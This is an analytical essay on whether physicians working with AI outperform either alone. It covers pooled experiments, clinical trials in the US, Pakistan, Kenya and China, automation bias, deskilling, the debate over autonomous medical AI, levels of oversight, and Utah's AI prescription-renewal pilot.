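*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and people working with AI. The tasks ranged from medical decisions to spotting fake hotel reviews. The researchers put the results on one scale, called Hedges' g, by dividing each difference in average performance by the spread of scores.

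People with AI outperformed people without it by 0.64 standard deviations, so the average person with AI did better than about 74% of people working unaided. But the combination scored 0.23 standard deviations below whichever was better alone, the person or the AI.

That average hides a large difference. When people were stronger than the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46. When the AI was stronger, the combination fell 0.54 short of it. Two experiments with the same design show the contrast, because in both the AI was right 73% of the time:

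| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photos | 81% | 73% | 90% |

The formula gives the minimum number of mistakes the advice corrected. On the bird photos, errors fell from 19 to 10 per 100, so the advice corrected at least 9 of every 19. On the hotel reviews, it corrected at least 14 of every 45. Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesize that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI, but the pooled results cannot confirm this.

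In more than 95% of the systems in the analysis, the AI gave its input and a person made the final decision, as with most clinical AI. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation made no significant difference on average.

The experiments date from before mid-2023, and most tested older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis in October 2026 for generative AI, the family that includes LLMs, using almost entirely new studies. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53, but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone, by 0.35. The second figure is less certain because only 171 of the 1,955 results included a measurement of the AI alone. AI agents also searched for the studies and extracted the data, with small checks by the researchers.

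In the newer studies, people and AI together did better when they handled different parts of a task. This fits the earlier finding that having both make the same decision tends to waste the AI's advantage, but the studies also differed in many other ways.

### Physicians given a language model

The best-known medical example is a late 2023 trial reported in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo et al., 2024). Fifty US physicians had an hour to work through up to six vignettes. Half could use GPT-4 as well as their usual reference works, and the rest had only the reference works. Graders scored each physician's possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

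Physicians' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, but this comparison is rough because it rests on three runs over the same six cases, and the researchers wrote its prompts more carefully than a busy physician would. They suggested poor prompting as one reason the physicians gained so little. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effect on clinical reasoning, notes that the trial did not test any of the proposed explanations.

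Later trials found larger gains. In a trial of 58 physicians in Pakistan, published in *Nature Health*, those who used GPT-4o scored 71% for diagnostic reasoning and those with conventional resources scored 43%, according to a notice from LUMS, the university that ran it. The trial's preprint, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, reports that all participants trained in AI, including LLMs, before the researchers assigned them to groups.

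Training may have helped, but both groups received it, so the trial can't isolate its effect. The physicians in Pakistan also started from a much lower score than the Americans, though on different cases, which left more room for the advice to improve their answers. *Impact of LLM Assistance on Physician Decision-Making*, a trial of 249 physicians in Indonesia, Kenya and the Netherlands, also found that access to GPT-4o improved performance on vignettes.

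*Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations*, a November 2026 study by Bergamaschi, Rajput and colleagues at Google, gives enough detail to estimate both c and m. Nine primary care physicians wrote management plans for 200 vignettes, one physician per case. Each physician then saw a plan from Google's Gemini and could revise their own. An automated grader compared the plans with published clinical guidance.

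The share of plans that followed the guidance rose from 50.5% (101 plans) to 70.0% (140 plans). Only six plans got worse, so the advice spoiled at most 6% of the plans that already followed the guidance and must have corrected between 39% and 45% of the rest. These rates are close to the made-up ones above, with fewer spoiled answers.

The physicians gained most on the cases they knew least about, those that called for a specialist. Their score on these cases doubled from 30.2% to 60.4%, and they left only 7.5% of their plans unchanged, compared with 22.1% on ordinary clinic cases.

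Several features of the study probably inflate the gain. No control group of physicians took a second look without AI, so some of the improvement may come from looking again. The grader, a Gemini model, gives higher scores to complete lists of tests and referrals, which an LLM produces easily and a physician with a queue of patients does not. The assisted physicians also probably did no better than the AI. On a larger set of 3,200 similar cases, even the weakest of the seven Gemini models that Bergamaschi and colleagues tested followed the guidance 71.6% of the time unaided.

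### How often specialists caught the AI's mistakes

A study from China, *Human–AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (Huang, Ling and colleagues, 2026), shows how physicians responded when the AI was wrong. It introduces PULSE, an LLM agent that searches the medical literature, and tests it on 82 difficult cases of hormone disease. PULSE ranked the right diagnosis first in 47 cases (57.3%), while five junior specialists working without it averaged 34.6%.

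The five specialists then read PULSE's output and could change their answers. They corrected between 35.4% and 47.2% of their wrong diagnoses. All five became more accurate, scoring between 47.6% and 56.1%, but none reached PULSE's score.

The published totals also show that the specialists added little as a check on PULSE. After reading its advice, no specialist had the right answer in more than three of the 35 cases PULSE got wrong, and each had a wrong answer in 4 to 10 of the 47 cases PULSE got right. Each specialist therefore finished with fewer correct answers than PULSE alone.

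Six other physicians (three junior specialists and three residents) saw PULSE's output from the start. Their answers agreed with it less closely than those of the physicians who diagnosed first, and their accuracy ranged from 45.1% to 62.2%, so at least one of them was more accurate than PULSE. This seems to conflict with the common advice that physicians should form their own opinion before looking at the AI's. But with so few people in each group, differences between individuals could explain the result.

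### The Kenyan clinics

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in Nairobi, staffed mainly by clinical officers, who train for about three years and see patients on their own. Its tool, AI Consult, uses GPT-4o to check the notes in the background during a visit. It shows green when it finds no problem, yellow for advice the clinician may open, and red for a concern the clinician must acknowledge before continuing.

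NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* describes a visit by a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose. The clinical officer thought he had a cold. A yellow alert from the AI tool pointed out his fast heart rate and suggested checking his heart. She listened, heard an abnormal sound, and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect. The AI had only her notes, but its alert led her to find a sign they didn't include.

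*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without an AI tool. Physicians who reviewed the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had the tool. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of these clinicians' patients said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the other patients, a difference that could be due to chance. Several of the researchers work for OpenAI, which makes the model behind the tool. The reviewers judged care from the notes, and a tool that prompts clinicians to write fuller notes can make care look better than it was.

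A later randomised trial, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues), assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without the tool and analysed 9,347 of their patients. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, as judged by experts.

Treatment failed in 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other group. After the researchers adjusted for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, with an uncertainty range from 45% lower to 8% higher. The groups were unevenly spread across the clinics, which probably explains why the raw failure rate was higher with AI but the adjusted odds were lower. A panel rated the AI group's diagnoses, notes and treatment plans higher.

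Most primary care patients recover regardless of their care, so the tool had few bad outcomes to prevent. If 20 in every 1,000 treatments fail and better advice prevents a quarter of those failures, there are five fewer failures per 1,000 treatments, which is also what the trial's adjusted estimate implies. One of the researchers told NPR that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference.

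In the trial, experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged 91.8% mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The experts thought the clinician's response was justified in only 28.4% of cases. In some of the others, clinicians may have had reasons that the notes leave out, such as a patient who couldn't afford the test. Even so, a good deal of sound advice had no effect.

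### Advice on treating sepsis

Clinicians have responded differently to models built on structured data than to LLMs that read notes. In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, 24 intensive care clinicians saw recommendations from a version of the AI Clinician. Some ignored the advice and some trusted it, but often they negotiated. They might, for example, accept the vasopressor dose but hold back on the fluid until the next results.

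Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, tested whether this helps. Their model finds similar past patients in MIMIC-IV and estimates the risk of death under each of 12 combinations of fluid and vasopressor. They scored it on past records using much the same weighting method that overstated the AI Clinician's performance. It outperformed physicians overall but did significantly worse in complicated cases.

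The researchers gave six complicated vignettes to 228 US critical care physicians. Five sepsis experts had already rated every possible treatment for each case. Each physician saw one type of advice and handled one case without any.

| Advice shown | Physicians chose an optimal treatment | Result if they had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | not applicable |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
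| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Physicians who saw a single recommendation did far better than the recommendation itself. They also did better than physicians without advice, but the difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.077). This matches the pattern in the 106 experiments, where people gained from AI that was weaker than they were.

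The negotiation that the earlier study described seems to explain this. When the recommendation was poor, physicians tended to choose a treatment one step away from it, with slightly more fluid or less vasopressor. These neighbouring choices were optimal much more often than more distant ones. Several physicians wrote that the advice made them think harder about the case.

Physicians took some of the AI's advice at face value. When shown a single recommendation, they chose exactly that treatment 26.8% of the time, compared with 8.0% for physicians who had not seen it, and the increase was about as large for bad advice as for good. Judging treatments by expert ratings also favours physicians, because the experts were specialists like them. Nobody yet knows whether the treatments the experts preferred save more lives.

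### Trusting too much and too little

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny, raises m in the formula because physicians give up right answers when the AI is wrong. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of AI training. Those given error-free LLM advice scored 84.9% on diagnosis, and those given advice that included errors scored 73.3%.

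The physicians could choose whether to consult the LLM and had been trained on its weaknesses, but neither safeguard removed the problem. The trial measured how much worse physicians did with bad advice than with good. It had no group working without AI, so it does not show whether the physicians would have done better alone.

How the AI presents its answer also matters. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, showed physicians GPT-4's suggestions on medical images with different kinds of explanation. Step-by-step reasoning led to the most accurate diagnoses, while a list of alternative diagnoses made physicians more likely to follow wrong suggestions, according to the summary *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy*. Doctors are used to reading such lists from colleagues, which may be why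 they were less cautious.

Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject an algorithm's advice even when the algorithm is more accurate. It lowers c, because physicians keep wrong answers that the AI would have corrected. It appears in 75% of studies of algorithmic advice and is strongest among experts, according to epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026), which summarises an August 2026 *JAMA* article by Emanuel and colleagues. Two of that article's four authors have commercial interests in autonomous medical AI. The Kenyan clinicians' response to the red alerts also looks like algorithm aversion.

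Measures against one of these problems can worsen the other. If a hospital warns its physicians that the AI makes mistakes, they may keep more of their own right answers and also more of their wrong ones. With p = 0.5 and a more suspicious physician, m might fall from 0.1 to 0.05 and c from 0.4 to 0.25. Accuracy would then drop from 65% to 60%, even though the physician follows bad advice half as often. Physicians do better when they can more reliably tell good advice from bad, and they can learn to do that only from knowledge of the case or of where the AI tends to fail.

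### When review catches errors and when it adds them

Hospitals often describe the physician as a safety check on the AI, and the formula also applies to that arrangement. If the AI is right with probability a, and the reviewing physician corrects a share k of its errors but overturns a share s of its right answers, the final accuracy is a(1 − s) + (1 − a)k.

A reviewer who corrects 40% of an AI's errors but overturns 10% of its right answers would raise a 75% accurate AI to 77.5% and lower a 90% accurate AI to 85%. In 1,000 cases, the more accurate AI makes 100 errors, of which the reviewer corrects 40, but the reviewer also overturns 90 of its 900 right answers. To improve that AI's accuracy, the reviewer would have to overturn fewer than 40 of the 900 right answers, or about 4%.

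As AI improves, a physician's review therefore becomes harder to justify on accuracy alone, unless the physician also gets better at knowing when to intervene. The five specialists who reviewed PULSE's answers caught at most 9% of its errors and overturned 9% to 21% of its correct answers. They did worse than PULSE on these cases and had only the same written file.

Physician review is more likely to help when the physician has information that the AI lacks. Suppose an AI recommends ordinary monitoring for the woman with black stools because her record omits her blood thinner. A physician who has asked about her medicines can correct that plan without being the better diagnostician. If the physician only rereads the same file and has a different hunch, the override is more likely to be one of the mistakes counted in s.

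The swap test on bleeding patients suggests that physicians do sometimes have such information. But a physician can sign the AI's draft without adding any of it, so a hospital that wants to use this information needs to ask for it, for example by having the physician check the patient's medicines and wishes before reading the draft.

### Does using AI make physicians worse?

Deskilling is the loss of a skill through relying on a machine to do the work. If it happens, k falls over time and the physician's review catches less. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a physician uses a camera to look for growths in the bowel. Some centres use AI that marks suspicious spots on the live video.

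*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) compared colonoscopies that physicians performed without AI in the three months before and the three months after four Polish centres introduced AI in late 2021. Physicians found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before the change and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) after it. The drop was 6.0 percentage points, with a confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5.

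A drop that large would matter, because undetected adenomas can become cancers. But this was a before-and-after comparison, and other things changed at the same time. The total number of examinations, including those with AI, nearly doubled from 795 to 1,382, so physicians may have been more rushed. They found adenomas in 25.3% of the examinations they did with AI, also below the earlier 28.4%. A heavier workload could lower detection both with and without AI, and so could a loss of skill that the AI only partly made up for.

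The study covered 19 experienced physicians for three months, which is too short to show whether the effect lasts or grows. The result also may not carry over to diagnosing from a patient's history, because detecting spots on a video depends on sustained attention.

Some evidence from the Kenyan clinics points in the other direction. During the 2025 study, the share of visits in which the clinicians' first entries triggered a red alert fell from 45% to 35%. Korom and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the clinicians were learning from the tool, but the clinicians may also have learned to word their notes to avoid alerts. The Polish researchers' design could settle that question, because it measures how clinicians perform on days when the AI is switched off.

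## What are the arguments for and against keeping AI in an auxiliary role?

The usual arguments for an auxiliary role are good reasons to keep people involved in care, but most don't show that a physician must approve every decision. Missing information is a reason for someone to question and examine the patient, and the risk that a model fails at a new hospital is a reason to test it there. The case for a physician's involvement is strongest when the treatment choice depends on what the patient wants, or when no study has settled which treatment works.

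The opposing view is that physician supervision of AI will itself eventually harm patients. The main statement of this view is *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, published in *JAMA* in August 2026 and written by the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel, his University of Pennsylvania colleague Abe Baker-Butler, the venture capitalist Vinod Khosla, and Khosla's son Neal, who runs the virtual clinic Curai Health.

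### The case against supervision

Emanuel and colleagues argue that LLMs already outperform physicians at gathering information from patients, diagnosing, choosing tests, recommending treatment and managing several chronic diseases, according to Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026). They say that once AI alone is reliably better than physicians alone at a task, a physician who corrects it will make care worse. They cite Vaccaro and colleagues' pooled analysis of 106 experiments, and a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies in which physicians working with AI did no better than AI alone. They expect autonomous AI to be ready for some clinical work, perhaps a lot of it, by 2030.

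They use chess as a model for how this could go. A computer beat the world champion in 1997, and an unaided human last beat an unaided computer in 2005. By 2017, computers alone were stronger than the best teams of people and computers. But a chess program has complete information about the position and every game has an undisputed result, while in clinical care the information is often incomplete and the outcome open to dispute.

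Most of the evidence on the five tasks comes from simulated cases. In one study, OpenAI's o3 ranked the right diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, compared with 15.9% for 20 internal medicine physicians on 302 of those cases. In another, Microsoft's diagnostic system was right about four times as often as physicians, but those physicians worked without colleagues, textbooks or the internet. According to Southwick (2026), in *Ezekiel Emanuel*, the cardiologist Eric Topol objected that AI's advantage in real-world medicine "remains unproven". Emanuel agrees that real-world studies are scarce, and says this is because there is a lack of rules for approval, liability and payment. Regulators will probably want such studies before they write the rules, so both the studies and the rules may take a long time.

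In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, Ranji objects that improving easily measured steps, such as following guidelines, does not always help patients. He points to the Kenyan trial, in which AI advice improved notes and treatment plans without a clear effect on treatment failure. His warning is fair, but the trial compared clinicians with and without AI advice, so it doesn't show how AI alone would have done. The same warning applies to the belief that supervision protects patients, which also rests mostly on written cases.

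Emanuel and colleagues make exceptions for surgery and other physical procedures, which they leave to people. They also regard radiology, epocrates notes, as work that physicians and AI do best together, because AI alone has not reliably beaten physicians at it. Both Khoslas stand to profit from autonomous care, which is a reason to check the evidence closely. But Kolata, in *A.I. Is Making Doctors Answer a Question*, also quotes a Dr Chen, who has not worked with AI companies, on whether it is time to "get out of the way and let a computer take over". Prasad, a physician, calls the article's central claim entirely possible and describes the online reaction from other physicians as fierce.

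### What the medical profession wants

In its June 2026 policies, the American Medical Association (AMA) rejects AI as an autonomous decision-maker. The AMA also opposes licensing AI as a physician, as the title of its *Who can be licensed as a physician?* implies. The American College of Physicians holds that AI should complement clinicians' decisions rather than replace them.

Medical Economics' *Physicians have 5 responsibilities that AI will not replace* (2026) describes a list of lasting physician responsibilities, including human connection and clinical judgement, that the AMA and the Digital Medicine Society published in August 2026. Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026) reports that the AMA's chief executive, John Whyte, when asked about the *JAMA* article, questioned whether performing a diagnostic test is the practice of medicine at all. His answer, perhaps unintentionally,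 weakens the case for keeping AI auxiliary, because if diagnosis is only one part of medicine, AI could do that part alone while physicians do the rest.

The AMA's position on AI agents is also less absolute than its slogans. Bruce (2026), in *AMA*, reports that the association's October 2026 framework holds that such systems must earn clinical authority through evidence, so they could presumably be given some if the evidence were strong enough.

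Practising physicians are firmer about keeping AI in an auxiliary role. In a survey by the physician network Sermo, 99% said that physicians should keep final authority over AI-assisted recommendations, and none thought AI should manage routine decisions without oversight, according to eMarketer's *Doctors and AI advocates clash over who should make clinical decisions*. Hospitals that try autonomous AI can therefore expect resistance from their staff. The survey doesn't show whether physicians or AI would make better decisions, and physicians, like investors, have a stake in the answer.

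### Somebody has to gather the information

Physicians notice things that no record contains, such as sweat on the forehead, cold hands, a trembling voice and a firm lump under the fingers (Yang and Liu, 2026, *The Warmth of Medicine*). Robert Wachter (2026), in *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited*, defends the physician's role partly because patients usually don't know which facts matter, so somebody has to draw those facts out. He cites an Oxford study in which AI diagnosed much less accurately from lay people's descriptions of a case than from a clinical vignette.

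Emanuel and Baker-Butler reply that the lay people in that study were describing someone else's symptoms. In their example, a participant read that the patient had the worst headache of their life, which can be a sign of bleeding in the brain, but told the AI about a "bad headache". They think a patient would have called it the worst of their life. That is likely for a headache, but some patients play down their symptoms, and the objection does not show how often they do.

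They also cite a comparison in which AMIE and physicians questioned actors by text and specialists rated the questioning. The specialists rated questions about the main complaint favourably in 97% of cases for AMIE and 50% for physicians. For questions about medicines, which could reveal that the woman with black stools was taking a blood thinner, the figures were 68% for AMIE and 45% for physicians. AMIE was clearly better, but about a third of its medicine histories still did not get a favourable rating.

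The best evidence against keeping AI in an auxiliary role is a study by Zeltzer and colleagues of 461 real visits, published in the *Annals of Internal Medicine*. An AI questioned patients in an online chat and recommended treatment. Physicians then saw the same patients with access to the AI's recommendations, and their own recommendations were worse. The physicians may not have read the AI's advice, so the study is better evidence of how AI compares with physicians than of how physicians perform when they use AI.

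AI can therefore do much of the questioning of patients. It cannot yet press on an abdomen, but a nurse can do that and write down the findings, as the nurses in Boston did in the notes that o1 read. The argument from missing information shows that a trained person should examine the patient before AI acts on a case where the examination matters, but not that this person must also make the diagnosis or choose the treatment.

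### Catching the AI's mistakes

A physician who checks every case might catch the AI's mistakes, which matters most when a hospital uses a model trained on data from a different kind of hospital. For example, the intensive care model of Ismukhamedova and colleagues was much less accurate outside Boston.

Emanuel, however, told Southwick that if AI is right 99.9% of the time, a physician who overrules it is more likely to introduce an error than to correct one.

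No study in this field has found AI to be that accurate on a broad medical task. The argument also gives every error equal weight. Suppose a reviewer corrects 4 errors that would have killed patients but wrongly overturns 40 right answers, each of which leads to an extra blood test. The review lowers accuracy but is still worth having. Emanuel and colleagues' evidence is mostly about accuracy, so it can't show that supervision harms patients unless the reviewer's mistakes are about as serious as the AI's.

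Reviewing cases one at a time is a poor way to detect that a model has become less accurate. If its accuracy fell from 90% to 80% after a move, a physician who handled ten of its cases a week would see about two errors a week instead of one, and might recognise neither. An auditor who checked a random 200 cases against the patients' later diagnoses would find about 40 errors instead of 20, a difference too large to be chance. The AMA wants regular audits of the AI tools that insurers use to review care, with extra audits after significant changes to a model. Hospitals could apply the same rule to diagnostic tools.

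Emanuel accepts that hospitals need skilled physicians in case a power cut or cyberattack takes the computers offline. This is a good reason to guard against deskilling. But physicians could maintain their skills by handling some cases without AI, which would probably train them better than signing drafts written by AI.

### Who answers for a bad outcome?

Parsons and Rodman, physicians at the University of Virginia and Harvard, accept that AI increasingly matches or surpasses physicians at diagnosis. But they argue that it cannot accept risk or take responsibility for the outcome, according to UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026). An AI program cannot be sued or struck off a medical register.

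But a company can be held responsible for its program. Wachter and Emanuel, who disagree about the physician's future role, both support licensing clinical AI roughly as authorities license clinicians, according to Penn LDI's *AI Chatbot Boosts HPV Vaccine Intent–But Effects Fade*. In the version described in Penn LDI's *U.S. Health Care Has a Decision-Making Problem. Can AI Help?*, each hospital would approve an AI for particular functions and could withdraw a permission if the AI's results fell below a threshold.

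Making the company liable has a practical advantage because usually only the developer can fix a flaw in the program, and blaming the physician who signed would leave it in place. The flaw would also repeat at every hospital that runs the program, whereas a physician's mistake harms that physician's own patients.

Keeping AI in an auxiliary role may also be unfair to physicians. Michelle Mello, a legal scholar at Stanford, asks whether a physician should bear the blame for trusting an AI that was right the last 20 times, according to Health Populi's *Dr. Wachter Bets on A Giant Leap for AI in Health Care* (2026). An AI that is wrong in one case out of 20 will get 20 in a row right more than a third of the time (0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36), so the physician's experience is a weak guide to when the AI needs checking.

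For now, the law favours the auxiliary role. eMarketer points out that liability rules generally assume physicians exercise independent judgement when they use AI. Emanuel himself says that nobody has set up the liability rules autonomous AI would need, so a patient it harmed might not know whom to sue. Legislators could change this without any improvement in AI, but until they do, it is a serious reason for caution.

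Compensation is also only part of accountability. A family whose mother bled to death at home wants someone to explain what happened and what will change. A physician can do this without having approved the AI's decision beforehand, but only if the hospital gives them access to the AI's records and the power to suspend it.

### The patient's wishes

Choosing a treatment requires judging how bad each possible outcome would be, as well as forecasting the treatment's effects. In the earlier example, admitting every patient with a 10% risk of serious bleeding was best because a bleed at home counted as 20 times as bad as an unnecessary admission.

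But suppose one of those patients looks after a husband with dementia. An unnecessary stay is far worse for her, so she regards the bleed as only 5 times as bad as the stay. Her expected loss is 0.10 × 5 = 0.5 at home and 0.9 in hospital, so she should go home. Patients with the same forecast can therefore need opposite choices, even if the model is perfectly calibrated.

The AMA's August framework makes physicians responsible for decisions that reflect each patient's circumstances, preferences and goals. One could reply that these preferences are the patient's, so a physician has to ask about them or guess, and an AI can ask too.

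The reply works for a patient who can say what she wants, but less well for one who is confused or frightened, or whose children want something different. In those cases someone has to judge which wishes to follow, and it needs to be a person the family can argue with.

Software also contains value judgements that neither physicians nor patients chose. Yang and Liu cite commercial programs that turned out to be racially biased because they predicted the cost of a patient's care instead of illness, and spending understates illness in groups that get less care. A physician reading one score at a time would have been unlikely to notice the bias, so outsiders should inspect what a program is designed to predict before a hospital uses it.

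### When nobody knows the best treatment

For some decisions, such as how much fluid and vasopressor to give in sepsis, studies have not settled what works. Yang and Liu argue that physicians take responsibility when there is no guidance, as they do in an epidemic of an unknown disease. That is true, but taking responsibility doesn't show that they choose well, since physicians often disagree in such cases and can't all be right.

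The case against supervision is weaker when the right treatment is uncertain. Emanuel and colleagues want to remove the physician where AI is reliably better, but showing that it is better requires an agreed answer or a trial that measures outcomes. Other evidence can be misleading, as with the AI Clinician's high scores on past records. In a separate essay, *Medicine Needs to Get Serious About AI*, Vinod Khosla and a co-writer ask for experiments that put AI in control. For unsettled treatments, a randomised trial with a physician ready to step in is more defensible than general permission for AI to act alone.

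### Trust and the relationship with the patient

Yang and Liu argue that trust grows through repeated meetings, in which patients judge whether their physicians are steady and honest. They acknowledge contrary evidence from a study in which evaluators preferred a chatbot's answers to patients' questions over physicians' answers 78.6% of the time, and rated 45.1% of the chatbot's answers empathetic, compared with 4.6% of the physicians'. But they point out that such studies mostly use outside raters to judge single written exchanges. Nobody has tested whether a patient would feel the same over months of cancer treatment.

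Trust can also affect whether patients follow a plan. If 90% of an AI's plans are right and patients follow 60% of them, 54% of patients get the right treatment. If a physician's plans are right 80% of the time and patients follow 75% of them, 60% would get the right treatment. But in the insulin trial, patients with the voice program followed their instructions more often than those in usual care.

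Wachter compares physicians to hotel doormen. A hotel that replaces its doorman with an automatic door may find out only later what else he did. Emanuel and Baker-Butler answer that keeping a doorman doesn't kill anybody, whereas physicians misdiagnose about 12 million cases a year. That figure doesn't show how many of those errors AI would avoid, so it can't be compared directly with whatever patients would lose if AI replaced physicians. Still, the doorman comparison warns only of possible hidden losses, and a hospital could look for them by introducing AI in a few clinics first.

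A physician or nurse could also keep the relationship with a patient while AI chose the tests. But patients may want an advocate as well as company, and someone who cannot challenge a decision can do little to advocate for them. The argument from trust therefore supports a patient's right to see a person who can reopen the AI's decision. It does not justify stopping patients who prefer the AI from using it.

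### Where no physician is available

Axios' *Future of Health Care* quotes advocates who think that keeping today's overstretched health system as it is would be more dangerous than using AI. They want AI to manage routine tasks while physicians concentrate on complex decisions.

An AI that is less accurate than a physician can still benefit a district with too few physicians. Suppose 1,000 people need advice and the district's only physician has time for 300. If she is right 85% of the time, 255 people get the right advice. If an AI that is right 70% of the time advises the other 700, another 490 do. The district is better off as long as the wrong advice does less harm than the right advice does good.

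Wrong advice can be worse than none, because some of the 210 people the AI would misadvise might have gone to a hospital if it hadn't reassured them. The AI also can't treat patients, so even if it told the woman with black stools to go to hospital tonight, she would still need the hospital to stop her bleeding.

The argument counts against case-by-case approval only if approvals use up the physician's scarce time. If approving a draft took a quarter as long as a visit, this physician could approve all 1,000 drafts. The argument also depends on the shortage being real. A government could treat AI as a reason not to pay for physicians in poor districts, then use the resulting shortage to justify relying on AI.

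The quality of the available physicians also matters. Feng and colleagues' method replaced a larger share of the doctors who had worked only in township clinics than of those who had worked only in county hospitals. AI may therefore add most in places with the fewest specialists. Those places are also the least able to check its accuracy, so someone else, such as a national regulator, would have to.

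### Degrees of oversight

Liu and Liu (2026), in *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action*, sort clinical AI into five levels. At A0 it supplies information, and at A1 it gives advice. At A2 it prepares an order that takes effect only if a person authorises it for that patient. At A3 it acts within set limits without that authorisation, and at A4 it manages care and adapts over time. The level applies to a task in its setting, not to a whole product, so one system could order routine blood tests at A3 and prepare prescriptions for blood thinners at A2. Liu and Liu regard greater autonomy as optional.

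Physicians can oversee an AI without approving every case. They can take over unusual cases or check a sample of its work.

| Form of oversight | What the physician does | Where the arguments support it |
|---|---|---|
| Approving each case | Authorises every order before it takes effect | Treatments that depend on the patient's wishes or are hard to reverse, and cases in which the physician knows something the AI doesn't |
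| Handling exceptions | Takes over cases that meet set conditions | Tasks at which AI is stronger on most cases, especially where physicians are scarce |
| Reviewing samples | Checks a random share of past cases | Detecting a fall in accuracy, and holding a hospital or company to account |

Reviewing a sample of cases after the AI has acted comes too late to protect the patients in that sample. Having physicians handle exceptions can protect patients in time, and it may avoid much of the harm that Emanuel and colleagues expect from supervision. Suppose an AI is right in 900 of 1,000 cases and refers the 200 it is least sure of to a physician. If 60 of its 100 errors are among those 200, the AI would have got the other 140 right. A physician who gets 160 of the 200 right raises the total from 900 to 920. A reviewer who checks all 1,000 cases, corrects 40% of the errors and overturns 10% of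 the right answers would lower it to 850.

Referring exceptions to a physician helps only if the physician does better than the AI on those cases. In this example, a physician who got fewer than 140 of the 200 right would lower the total. The AI's confidence must also be low on the cases it would get wrong. It wouldn't refer the woman whose blood thinner caused her black stools, since nothing in her record would lower its confidence in its plan. A hospital can catch some of these cases with rules that don't depend on the AI's confidence, such as referring any patient whose medicines nobody has checked in person or who a nurse thinks looks worse than her numbers.

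## Where may AI already act without a physician?

Very few medical AI systems may act before a physician has looked at the case. The clearest US example is IDx-DR, which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised in 2018. It analyses retinal photographs of people with diabetes and identifies which patients a primary care clinic should refer to an eye specialist, without a clinician interpreting the photographs.

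Utah has gone further by authorising AI to renew prescriptions and, since October 2026, to write first prescriptions for acne. But physicians approve every prescription in the first stage of both programmes, and the renewal programme was still at that stage in August 2026.

### Renewing prescriptions in Utah

Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can set aside a state rule for one company for up to 12 months at a time, to learn whether the rule should change. In October 2025 it signed an agreement with Doctronic, which runs a health chatbot. The state normally lets only licensed professionals prescribe, but it agreed not to enforce that rule when Doctronic's AI renews a prescription. The renewal service opened in January 2026.

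Utah's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out how Doctronic's program may renew a prescription. The patient proves her identity and photographs the label or pill bottle. The program then checks Surescripts, a national network that holds pharmacies' dispensing records, for a newer prescription. Next it asks the patient about side effects, other medicines, allergies, new illnesses, overdue laboratory tests and whether the drug is working. It may renew the drug for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it may not start a drug or change a dose.

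The agreement covers 191 common drugs, including treatments for high blood pressure, diabetes and depression, but excludes controlled substances. A case goes to a physician if Surescripts lists a different dose, the patient's answers conflict, or her condition looks complicated. The patient or her pharmacist can also ask for a physician at any point.

In May 2026, Utah published results from the first five months of its pilot. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the other 28% to a physician, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. Physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as laboratory results, before approving the rest. They considered 31% of the referrals overcautious. In 1,000 requests, that would mean about 655 renewals that physicians agreed with, 65 that they questioned,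 193 justified referrals and 87 unnecessary ones.

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives a more favorable figure of 97%, which counts renewals that either the first or a second physician found appropriate. But the second physician reviewed only renewals that the first had not approved, so the second opinion could only raise the rate. The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, though the state has started an independent review.

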